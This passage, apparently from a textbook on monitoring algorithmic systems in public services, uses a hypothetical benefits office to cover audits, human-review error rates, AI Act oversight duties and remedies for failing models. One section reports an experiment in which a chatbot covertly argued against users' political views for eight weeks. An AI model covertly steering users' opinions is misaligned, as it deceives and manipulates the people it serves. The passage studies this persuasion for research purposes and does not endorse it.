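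The comparison requires the office to run two procedures side by side, and it raises an ethical objection. If the system helps, the office withholds a benefit from the comparison group, and if it harms, the office exposes everyone else to that harm. As with withholding alerts from patients, the objection is weakest while nobody knows which procedure is better. Budzyń and colleagues considered the Polish arrangement acceptable because colonoscopy with and without the software were both part of routine care. The objection becomes much stronger as evidence comes in, so the office should decide before the start which result would end the comparison early.

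A staggered introduction leaves no one out permanently. Suppose three benefits offices, chosen at random from six, start using the score in January and the other three start a year later. During that year, the share of eligible applicants who give up rises from 10 to 13 per cent in the first three offices and from 10 to 11 per cent in those still waiting. The estimated effect of the score is (13 − 10) − (11 − 10), or 2 percentage points.

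The calculation assumes that the share would have risen equally in all six offices without the score. A factory closure near one office could easily make this false, and six offices are too few for such local events to cancel out. The comparison also ends when the last office starts, so staggering the starts over one year can't measure an effect that takes three years to appear. The method loses less goodwill than a permanent comparison group, since an organisation can rarely train everyone at once anyway. Applicants at the first offices still bear the risk of an unproven system, but choosing the order at random at least avoids always running the trial in the poorest district.

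### Following people, and using early signs

The office can detect some harms only by following the same people for years. It could list the 600 people the score flagged in its first three months and later check how many fell behind with the rent, applied again or lost a benefit they were entitled to. To know whether these numbers are high, it needs a similar group from before launch, which it can form by running the score on old applications. It then has to assume that nothing else, such as a jump in rents, affected the two groups differently.

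It also has to assume that the people it can still reach resemble those it can't. Suppose it reaches 420 of the 600, and 42 of them, or 10 per cent, have rent arrears. If 30 per cent of the missing 180 have arrears, the true figure is 96 out of 600, or 16 per cent. People who have lost their homes are particularly hard to reach, so the error will probably make the system look better than it is. Following people also means keeping and linking their personal data for years, even after they stop receiving anything from the office. And if the office sees a family falling into debt because of a wrongful investigation, it can't decently just record the debt and wait for the study to end.

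An early indicator, like the hospital readmissions that can stand in for a 90-day outcome, gives an answer sooner. The statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for relying on one in 1989. If L is the late outcome, E the early indicator and S whether the system is in use, then

P(L | E, S) = P(L | E)

In other words, once the early indicator is known, knowing whether the system was in use does not help predict the late outcome. The office might use the share of flagged applicants who answer its first letter within 30 days as an early sign of how many will eventually give up. If it then adds a text message reminding people to reply, more of them will answer, but just as many may eventually give up, at the next form instead.

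Colonoscopy has the same problem, so researchers use the adenoma detection rate as an early indicator, because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. But software may mostly help doctors find additional tiny growths that would never have become dangerous, and *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* describes the software's effect on cancer cases and deaths as still uncertain. Pedersen and colleagues counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead, because this requires no laboratory analysis. The figure is available sooner, but it is less directly linked to cancer cases and deaths, and doctors judge the size by eye.

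An early indicator costs little to collect, but it can lead an office to impose a harmful system on people, or withdraw a useful one, because of a number that doesn't matter to them. The office should therefore keep tracking a smaller group until the late outcome can be measured.

### Repeating the same audit

A repeated audit applies the same test at fixed intervals. To check for lost skill, the office could give each of its 20 investigators 20 prepared files a year to read without the score, half of them containing a planted error. If they find 160 of the 200 errors before launch and 140 a year later, the fall from 80 to 70 per cent is 2.3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The result is weak evidence about any one investigator, since finding seven errors instead of eight could easily be bad luck.

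The comparison assumes that the files are equally difficult each year. Investigators who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than usual, so the audit measures the skill they still have rather than the care they take in their daily work. At an hour per file, the audit takes 400 working hours a year. It puts no burden on applicants because the files are invented, but staff may reasonably object if managers use the results to discipline them. To identify the cause of a decline, the office would also need to give the same test to investigators in an office that doesn't have the score yet.

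### A slow effect that turned out to be small

These methods can also show that a feared effect is minor. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could gradually shift its users' opinions through a chatbot they use for everyday tasks. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters from three American states, and let them get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

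For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of those two groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the topic.

Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. The 95 per cent interval for the covert effect runs from about zero to 0.069. Covert persuasion may therefore have had no effect, and an effect more than a fifth as large as that of the open conversation is unlikely.

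The open conversation also served as a check on whether the survey questions could register a change of mind. Without it, a result near zero might have meant only that the questions were too crude. Weekly surveys, used to test whether the effect was building up, showed no detectable shift in any of the seven weeks and no clear upward trend.

The researchers also recorded how often the persuasion reached people. After five weeks, the topic had come up for only a third of the first group. They then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for all three groups, which brought the share to 60 per cent. Being in the first group raised a person's chance of having at least one conversation with the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this figure gives an estimate for those who had such a conversation because of the instruction:

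0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the rarity of the arguments explains only part of the difference. A passing remark about basic income may persuade less than a whole conversation about it.

The result comes from an eight-week experiment on one little-discussed policy, using a deliberately restrained instruction. A company that gave a stronger instruction might have a larger effect, although even in this experiment users in the first group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Participants were also paid to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more opportunities to influence them than ordinary use would. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter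 persuasive information, so the experiment is easier to defend ethically than the same practice would be at most companies, whose users have not agreed to it.

### A review schedule for the benefits office

The office can combine these methods in three reviews. The schedule below assumes that the office collected the comparison figures before launch and that neighbouring offices will start using the score at least a year later.

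| Review | What the office measures | What it compares this with | Result that requires action | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Investigations in each half of the city | An even split of applicants | More than 120 of 200 in one half | Check for a real difference in error rates; limit each half's share |
| One month | Flagged applicants who answer the first letter within 30 days | Applicants whom staff selected before launch | 10 percentage points fewer | Rewrite the letter; telephone those who did not answer |
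| One year | Planted errors that investigators find without the score | The same test before launch | 140 or fewer of 200, down from 160 | Have staff select some files without the score every month |
| One year | Eligible applicants who give up their claim | Offices still waiting for the score | A rise 2 points larger than theirs | Delay the introduction elsewhere; shorten investigations |
| Three years | Rent arrears and lost benefits among the first 600 people flagged | People from before launch whom the score would have flagged | 5 points more than in the earlier group | Compensate those harmed; change or end the use of the score |

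The one-month review mainly catches mistakes in how the office introduced the score, and provides figures for comparison in later reviews. The one-year review comes while some offices are still waiting, so its result can change what happens to their applicants. The office should hold the last review a few months before it has to renew the contract, even if that means waiting slightly less than three years. Otherwise it may pay for three more years and soon afterwards learn that the score has pushed people into debt.

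By then, the people who wrote the plan may have left. The office should set aside money at launch for the final review, and whoever replaces Osei, the equality officer, should take over the list of 600 people and the duty to find out what happened to them.

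## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

Suppose the benefits office also uses software that drafts 500 replies a day to applicants' emails. A reviewer reads each draft before the office sends it, and either approves it or overrides it by writing her own. This is real-time oversight, and it protects applicants only if she notices the mistakes.

Her decisions are also monitoring data. Each override records that a person disagreed with the software, and the office has that record the same day, whereas investigators may take weeks to close a file. But the log does not show whether she was right, and a bad draft she approved without reading has the same entry as a good one.

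### Misses and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem of signal detection, the psychological study of how well people pick out a signal from noise. A reviewer can fail by missing an error or by overriding a good output, and reducing one kind of failure often increases the other.

Suppose 10 of the 500 drafts contain an error. The reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the good drafts:

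Errors caught: 0.70 × 10 = 7

Errors missed: 10 − 7 = 3

Good drafts overridden: 0.05 × 490 ≈ 25

In the worst case, every wrong override would put a mistake into a correct reply, and applicants would get about 28 wrong replies a day instead of 10. If the reviewer's own version is just as good as the draft, the 25 overrides take up only her time. In general, the review does more good than harm if a missed error is more than 3.5 times as harmful as a wrong override (24.5 ÷ 7). A wrong deadline for an appeal could easily be that much more harmful than a clumsy rewrite.

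Telling her to override less often helps surprisingly little. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell bad drafts from good ones, written d′, from how much suspicion she needs before she acts. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate) = z(0.70) − z(0.05) = 0.52 + 1.64 ≈ 2.17

A d′ of zero would mean she was guessing. The table keeps her d′ at 2.17 and changes only how readily she overrides. The last column assumes the worst case, in which every wrong override produces a wrong reply.

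| When she overrides | Errors caught, of 10 | Good drafts overridden, of 490 | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Only when almost certain | 2.4 | 1 | 8.6 |
| When fairly sure | 4.4 | 5 | 10.5 |
| As in the example | 7 | 25 | 27.5 |
| At the slightest doubt | 9 | 92 | 93 |

In the worst case, the reviewer can't get below 8.6 wrong replies just by being more or less cautious. To get much lower, she has to get better at telling good drafts from bad ones, which probably takes more time per draft, more knowledge of the rules or a better display.

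The same figures limit what the office can learn from her log. She overrides about 32 drafts a day, and only 22 per cent of them contain an error. If the software's errors doubled to 20 a day, her overrides would rise to about 38, which the office would notice within a month. But they would rise just as much if the software stayed the same and she began wrongly overriding 6.3 per cent of good drafts instead of 5. The office therefore has to measure her accuracy before it can use her overrides to estimate the software's error rate.

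### Article 14 and four conditions for effective oversight

The AI Act's main rule on overseers is largely a rule about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official page with the text as amended in July 2026, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to supply the system in a form that lets overseers do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

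- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

When a system remotely identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

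Automation bias is the only psychological bias in the list. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. In the benefits office, for example, the provider can put a warning on the screen, but the office decides that one person will read 500 drafts a day.

A more general account comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the aim of reducing risk and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

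- Causal power: she can change the system or its effects. The reviewer lacks this if the software sends each draft after 60 seconds whether or not she has finished.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. She can't spot an outdated answer about lodgers if nobody has told her that the rule changed.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
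- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A bonus for clearing drafts quickly works against this.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so how much power or knowledge is enough depends on the risk. They match most of Article 14's list to the first three conditions but find little in it about intentions, since the law regulates what people do. They also note that the list covers understanding a system's output but not its input. A reviewer who can't see the applicant's original email could satisfy the list and still be unable to tell that the draft answers the wrong question.

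The first three conditions are also their conditions for moral responsibility. So if the office denies the reviewer the time or information she needs to find an error, she is not morally responsible for missing it, even if her name is on the approval.

### Accepting bad advice and overriding good advice

Even experts often accept a wrong suggestion. In *TechDispatch #2/2025*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a 2023 experiment from the journal *Radiology*. In it, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced group chose the right category for about 80 per cent of images when the suggestion was right, but for only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group dropped from 82 to 46 per cent. These gaps may overstate the damage from bad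 advice, because good advice may have raised the higher figures.

People outside the laboratory also rely too much on algorithmic systems. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

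American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but according to the studies Green cites, they often do so to detain people recommended for release on the basis of their scores. They also often treat black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In these cases the overrides introduced the bias, so frequent overrides do not prove that oversight is working.

Some of the evidence is positive. Both Green and Sterz et al. cite a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk tool's errors.

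*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often checked the tests one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops collected opinions and designs, so they can't show which approach catches more errors.

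### Green's case against requiring human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can avoid the restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. The other 21 rely on people judging outputs well, which Green argues people mostly can't do.

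Green is not convinced that the usual remedies work. Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. Explanations of a recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. The task is also inherently hard, because agencies often adopt an algorithm on the grounds that it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

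Green's second objection is that a requirement for human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. If the court doubted that the score was accurate and fair, it should have barred judges from using the score until it was improved.

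Oversight requirements also shift blame down to the people who use the system. After the Detroit arrest, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, who had not chosen to buy the system. The chief did so even though he admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show that the people assigned to oversee it are able to. It would test people and the algorithm together in experiments, first with laypeople, who are quicker to recruit, and then with the staff who will use it. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system before launch. After launch, the agency would monitor how staff use it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

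Green uses "human oversight" only for judgments about individual outputs as the algorithm produces them. The critique therefore does not apply to systemic oversight, which includes the post-launch monitoring that Green proposes.

### Can better conditions make it work?

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but warn against dismissing oversight before defining what makes it effective. They suggest exposing overseers to a system's errors in training, which can make them better at recognising errors later. They also suggest having reviewers form their own view before they see the output. This seems to reduce the output's influence on their judgment, although people like such systems less. Green, too, considers this approach promising. Gaube and colleagues add that finding a system's errors is harder than taking over when it fails, and that it is harder still for person and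 system together to make better decisions than either would alone.

Selecting which outputs to review can also help. Suppose the benefits office's software picks the 100 drafts most likely to be wrong, and these include 8 of the 10 errors. With five times as long for each draft, the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors she sees, or about 7. If she still wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the good drafts she reads, she overrides fewer than 5 instead of 25. Even in the worst case, applicants get about 7 wrong replies, compared with 10 without review. But nobody reads the other 400 drafts, so the office should check a small random sample of them, as it does with unflagged applications.

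This is a good argument for redesigning the reviewer's job, but the figures are assumptions, and only a test can show whether a real reviewer would reach them. The two sides are closer on the need for testing than they seem, and differ mainly over what to do before the results are in. Green would wait, which is safer where a mistake could take away someone's income or freedom. Having better reviewers also wouldn't address Green's objection to systems that are unjust even when accurate, such as one that expands surveillance.

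Some financial regulators doubt that checking individual outputs can work for generative AI. In February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that the approach was breaking down, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*. In May, Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. In their view, a firm should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as it would have done before it used AI. (Another version of the article names Iosco, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the Board.)

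This view fits Green's complaint that the people with the least influence get blamed. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that Britain's rules for holding senior managers responsible don't fully settle who answers for tools that increasingly make decisions on their own. And a manager who answers for all 500 replies has a strong reason to learn how many are wrong, but still needs someone to measure that.

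### Testing the reviewers

An auditor could check compliance with Article 14 by using a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that such a checklist is cheap but can confirm compliance without showing that oversight works. The alternative is to test whether overseers detect bad outputs and correctly override them, which takes money and expertise. They suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist gives no clear answer. The benefits office can do a simple version of the test during ordinary work.

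**Planted errors.** Each day, the office adds five drafts with a known error to the 500 and blocks them from going out even if the reviewer approves them. After 20 working days she has seen 100. If she caught 70, her true catch rate is probably between 60 and 78 per cent. Real drafts with one altered date or amount work well, because obvious mistakes would inflate her catch rate. The measured rate may still be too high, since planting makes errors more common and people tend to miss more of them when they are rare. Unlike the yearly test of investigators' skill, this test measures her attention on an ordinary day. The office should tell her that it plants errors, but not which drafts contain them.

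Suppose two reviewers share a system's drafts, and one overrides 1 per cent while the other overrides 12 per cent. At least one of them is probably doing the job badly, but the rates don't show which. A colleague should reread a sample of each reviewer's overrides, without knowing who made them, to see how many were justified. Some official guidance treats too few overrides as a sign that the decision is really automated. A low rate is a reasonable warning sign, but a minimum rate is a bad target because a reviewer can meet it by rewriting good drafts.

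Where staff can overrule a benefits score, the office should compare how often they do so for different groups. Suppose caseworkers can cancel a flag before an investigation starts. Over three months they cancel 6 of 120 flags on lone parents (5 per cent) and 72 of 480 on other applicants (15 per cent). Chance would rarely produce such a gap, but it could be justified if the flags on lone parents were more often right. The office should therefore also give caseworkers pairs of invented files that differ only in household type. If they cancel the flag more often for the couple than for the lone parent, they are adding a bias of their own.

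**Time per case.** With 500 drafts to check in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the reviewer has 54 seconds for each. Reading a 200-word draft takes most of that, which leaves almost no time to look up a rule. The office can work this out before it hires anyone. If she later typically approves drafts in eight seconds, that would mean she isn't reading them. A normal approval time is weaker evidence that she is, because she may have left the draft open or passed the work on. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026), an opinion piece, cites a report that several contractors who graded ChatGPT conversations lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

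If the reviewer corrects the same mistake about lodgers 30 times in a month, she has found a fault in the software, but applicants remain at risk until someone fixes it. The office should pick a few repeated corrections each quarter and trace who received them, when, and what that person did. EDPS describes what can happen when reviewers cannot influence decisions. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm.

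The office also needs to make problems easy to report. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after every override may approve drafts they would otherwise have corrected. But if reviewers give no reason for an override, nobody can tell a repeated fault from a matter of taste. The office could ask reviewers to click a reason on a short list after each override, and to explain in writing a few randomly chosen decisions, including approvals. Reviewers would then have no reason to approve a bad draft to avoid paperwork.

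## Choosing a response when a problem is found

Suppose investigators at the benefits office find errors in only 60 of one month's 200 flagged applications. The first trigger in the monitoring plan fires, and Berg, the head of investigations, has to respond before anyone knows why precision has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent. Berg should first confirm that the figure is real, find out whom the problem harms and limit the harm. Finding the cause and choosing a lasting remedy take longer.

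### From the alarm to a temporary measure

A data fault can set off an alarm by distorting either the monitoring figures or the score itself. If investigators have started closing some files with a new code, "corrected", that the analyst doesn't count as an error, only the measurement is wrong and no applicant has been harmed. But if the nightly import from the city registry failed for two weeks, the score used old addresses and flagged people because they had moved. The office then investigated those people needlessly, and repairing the import doesn't undo that. Checking the closing codes, the import logs and the weekly rescoring of 100 old applications should take a day or two. Berg should set a deadline for these checks, because otherwise they could become a reason to wait for months.

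Meanwhile Osei, the equality officer, can work out who is affected. In an ordinary month the score wrongly flags about 18 of the 300 lone parents who apply. If all 20 of the extra needless investigations fall on lone parents, that number rises to 38, and their risk of a needless investigation rises from 6 to almost 13 per cent while everyone else's stays the same. Osei also needs a list of names going back to when the fall began. If the office runs a CUSUM chart, the last date on which the sum was zero is a reasonable estimate of when that was.

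Whether Berg should keep using the score in the meantime depends on how well the alternative works. Suppose that before launch, staff selected 200 files a month by hand and found errors in 70 of them, a precision of 35 per cent. Compared with staff, a score with 40 per cent precision spares 10 people a month a needless investigation, while one with 30 per cent precision adds 10 such investigations. A result of 60 errors in 200 files means that the score's true precision is probably between 24 and 37 per cent. Staff would most likely do better, so Berg should go back to manual selection for now. If staff had found only 50 errors, keeping the weakened score would be less harmful than going back.

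A temporary measure should be quick and easy to reverse. Guan and colleagues mention the University of Michigan Hospital, which switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020 after the pandemic changed its mix of patients and the model began to raise false alarms. Staff can switch off an alert before anyone knows how to repair it.

### The cost of delay

At 30 per cent precision, the office investigates 140 people a month without cause instead of 120. The extra harm depends on how long the office takes to get from the alarm to a working remedy:

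Nine months: 9 × 20 = 180 people

Two months: 2 × 20 = 40 people

The slower repair takes seven months longer, so 140 more people are needlessly investigated. If most files take six weeks to close, the alarm comes about two and a half months after the fall, which adds another 50 people whichever repair is chosen. A temporary measure matters more the longer the lasting repair takes. Manual selection, for example, cuts the extra needless investigations from 20 a month to 10, so a nine-month repair would affect 90 people instead of 180.

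Real delays can be much longer. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), a simple rule-based risk profile at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, contributed to indirect discrimination in checks on students from 2012 to 2023.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Guan and colleagues say that applying the same fix to every problem is like treating a patient without a diagnosis. They describe a pneumonia risk model that performed worse after moving to a new hospital. Researchers traced the drop to a different policy for admitting patients to intensive care. The benefits office already has most of the evidence it needs to narrow down the cause.

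| What the office finds | Likely cause | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 old applications now get different scores | The provider changed the software | Return to the previous version |
| Registry entries are missing or out of date | Faulty data feed | Repair the feed and rescore the affected applications |
| Errors have become rarer in unflagged files too, and higher scores still go with more errors | Label shift, for example after a clearer form | Raise the cut-off |
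| Most of the extra wrong flags concern a new kind of applicant | Covariate shift | Have staff select files in that group until there are enough outcomes to retrain |
| Wrong flags began when a benefit rule changed | Concept drift | Select by hand, then retrain on cases decided under the new rule |
| A second reader finds errors that investigators missed | Hurried or over-trusting staff | Lower caseloads or retrain the staff, and leave the score alone |

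Several rows can apply at once, and sometimes the cause stays unknown. The office then has to choose a remedy that works whatever the cause, such as restricting the score or selecting by hand. Retraining is risky because, if investigators have stopped reading files, the office will be retraining the score on their mistakes.

### Comparing the remedies

The times below are rough estimates for the benefits office with a cooperative provider.

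| Remedy | Time needed | Evidence needed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct past decisions | Weeks to months | Names of those affected and the date the fault began | Takes staff away from new applications |
| Move the cut-off | A day | Share of errors in each score band | Misses more errors, or investigates more people |
| Recalibrate | Weeks | A few hundred recent outcomes | Hides the problem if the ranking is wrong |
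| Retrain | Months | Thousands of recent outcomes, some from unflagged files | Can bring new faults or entrench old ones |
| Restrict use to some groups or tasks | Days | Results for each group or task | Two procedures, which may treat people unequally |
| Return to manual work | A day, if staff still know how | A well-founded suspicion | Backlogs, and whatever biases staff have |
| Retire the system | Weeks to months | Signs that no affordable repair would beat the alternative | Leaves old flags and habits behind |

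Moving the cut-off is the fastest way to change the score itself. Suppose the 120 highest-scoring applications contain 48 of the 60 errors. If the office investigated only those applications, precision would return to 40 per cent and needless investigations would drop from 140 to 72. But the office would miss 12 errors that it now finds, and 48 is below the plan's minimum of 60, so the trigger would keep firing until the office either found a better remedy or openly accepted the loss.

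Recalibration changes the probability attached to each score and keeps the ranking. It would do nothing for the benefits office, which investigates the 200 highest scores whatever the numbers are. It matters where a fixed probability leads to action, as in a hospital that treats every patient with a predicted risk above 20 per cent. If an illness becomes rarer but looks the same in those who have it, the hospital can correct each prediction through its odds, the probability of illness divided by the probability of no illness:

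new odds = old odds × (odds of illness now ÷ odds of illness before)

Suppose the share of patients with the illness falls from 10 to 5 per cent. A predicted risk of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25, and the correction multiplies them by 0.47. The result is 0.12, or a risk of about 11 per cent, so the uncorrected model would have sent this patient for treatment unnecessarily. Guan and colleagues describe a comparison of five ways to update a clinical model, in which simple recalibration often did as well as more complex methods. In a second study, recalibration was sufficient in most cases, and full retraining was needed only after major shifts. Recalibration can't help when the relation between facts and outcomes has changed so much that the model ranks people wrongly.

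Restricting a system's use suits a problem that affects one group. Staff could select files from the 300 lone parents while the office keeps using the score for the other 1,700 applicants. This would end the disparity faster than retraining, provided staff aren't also biased against lone parents.

### How retraining can entrench a fault

Retraining an outdated model often works. Guan and colleagues report that retrained sepsis models did better than unchanged ones in simulations of the pandemic's effect. But retraining is risky when it uses data that the old model helped to create.

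Suppose 100 self-employed people apply each month and 20 of them make an error, but the score flags only 5 of the 100 and investigators find 2 errors. If the office counts every unflagged application as correct, the training data will contain 2 errors per 100 self-employed applicants instead of 20. The retrained score will then rate self-employed people as very low risk and flag even fewer of them, so the next round of data will contain even fewer of their errors. Leaving out the unflagged files doesn't solve the problem, because the only self-employed people left in the training data are the few the old score flagged.

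The office can use random checks of unflagged files to solve this problem. If it checks 50 of 1,800 unflagged applications a month, each one stands for 1,800 ÷ 50 = 36 applications and should count 36 times as much in training as a flagged file. The 24 errors found in a year of these checks represent 864 missed errors. Giving so much weight to so few cases makes the result unstable, so the office may need to check more files before it retrains.

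In medicine, treatment also distorts the data. If staff prevent enough cases to lower the recorded risk from 30 per cent to 18, a model retrained on those records might stop raising the alerts that kept patients well. In a study of hospital records that Guan and colleagues describe, repeated updates could instead raise the false alarm rate, even though the AUC appeared stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone, although old data are of little use after a rule change.

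Retraining can also make a model worse at cases it used to handle well, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This is one reason to test a revised version before release, including on groups that had no problem before.

### Past decisions and retired systems

Correcting the score protects future applicants but doesn't help those it has already harmed. The office should reopen the files on Osei's list, pay what it withheld and remove wrong findings from the records. It can do this before anyone has found the cause of the problem.

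Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined 40 campaigns to make organisations give up an algorithm, 24 of which had succeeded in at least one place. Organisations that withdrew a system already in use usually did not reconsider its past decisions. British exam boards were an exception, because after protests they replaced all the grades that an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments. Compensation was also rare. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had severely cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in the same position.

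Withdrawing the system leaves other problems behind. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) sorts them into six kinds, including contaminated records, procedures that still assume the system's output, lost staff skills and harm that nobody has put right. After three years the benefits office would have 7,200 flags in its files, at least 4,320 of them on applications without an error. If an investigator later treats "flagged in 2025" as grounds for suspicion, the score is still affecting people. Frimpong suggests a simple question for each kind, such as whether staff could competently do the original task today without the system.

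The evidence for these after-effects is uneven. Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has documented how Amazon's abandoned hiring tool affected its later recruitment. In the much better documented Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk model, and by 2021 compensation had reached fewer than half of the recognised victims.

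Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system. The organisation would archive the system's outputs and decision logs, check its data for contamination, keep an appeals channel open and name an officer responsible for the remaining harm. Frimpong hasn't tested the checklist, but the archive is worth having, because without it the organisation can't tell whose files to reopen.

### The duty to act and the power to stop a system

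The EU's AI Act obliges a deployer to suspend a high-risk system that may present a risk, and it also places duties on the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell its distributors and deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes with the deployer who reported it, and inform the authorities. The duty to correct or withdraw a system depends on a breach of the rules, and a fall in precision isn't necessarily a breach. The provider may argue that a score with 30 per cent precision still meets every requirement, so the office should set a minimum precision in the contract.

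National market surveillance authorities can force an operator to act on a problem. The European Commission's *Article 79* requires them to evaluate a system when they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk. If the system breaks the rules, they must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator doesn't take adequate action, they must restrict or prohibit the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Few organisations could retrain and test a model in three weeks, so in practice the deadline makes a quick correction or withdrawal more likely. The European Commission's *Article 82* lets an authority demand measures even when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, authorities can obtain a provider's documentation,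 data sets and source code to investigate, and complaints from individuals are an essential contribution to enforcement.

According to an annotated copy of *Article 79*, the authorities' procedure applies from 2 August 2026, but the provider's and deployer's duties for a benefits score begin only on 2 December 2027. Until then, the procedure may have little effect on such a score, because most of the requirements the score could breach don't yet apply.

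Courts and regulators can also stop a system under older laws. A Dutch court ended the use of a welfare fraud model because it violated the right to privacy, and the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Johnson and colleagues found that such enforcement took much longer than voluntary withdrawal, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement.

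### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam voluntarily stopped its welfare model, Smart Check. The city began designing it in 2019 to replace the caseworkers who decided which applications to send to investigators. Investigators could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

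The city trained the model on 3,400 earlier investigations. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. The inputs included assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model flagged every application with a score above 0.56.

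The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. Its criticism led the city to use fewer variables, but in March 2022 the council still asked the city to drop the experiment. The council argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate.

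To judge fairness, the city compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model that show how much depends on this choice:

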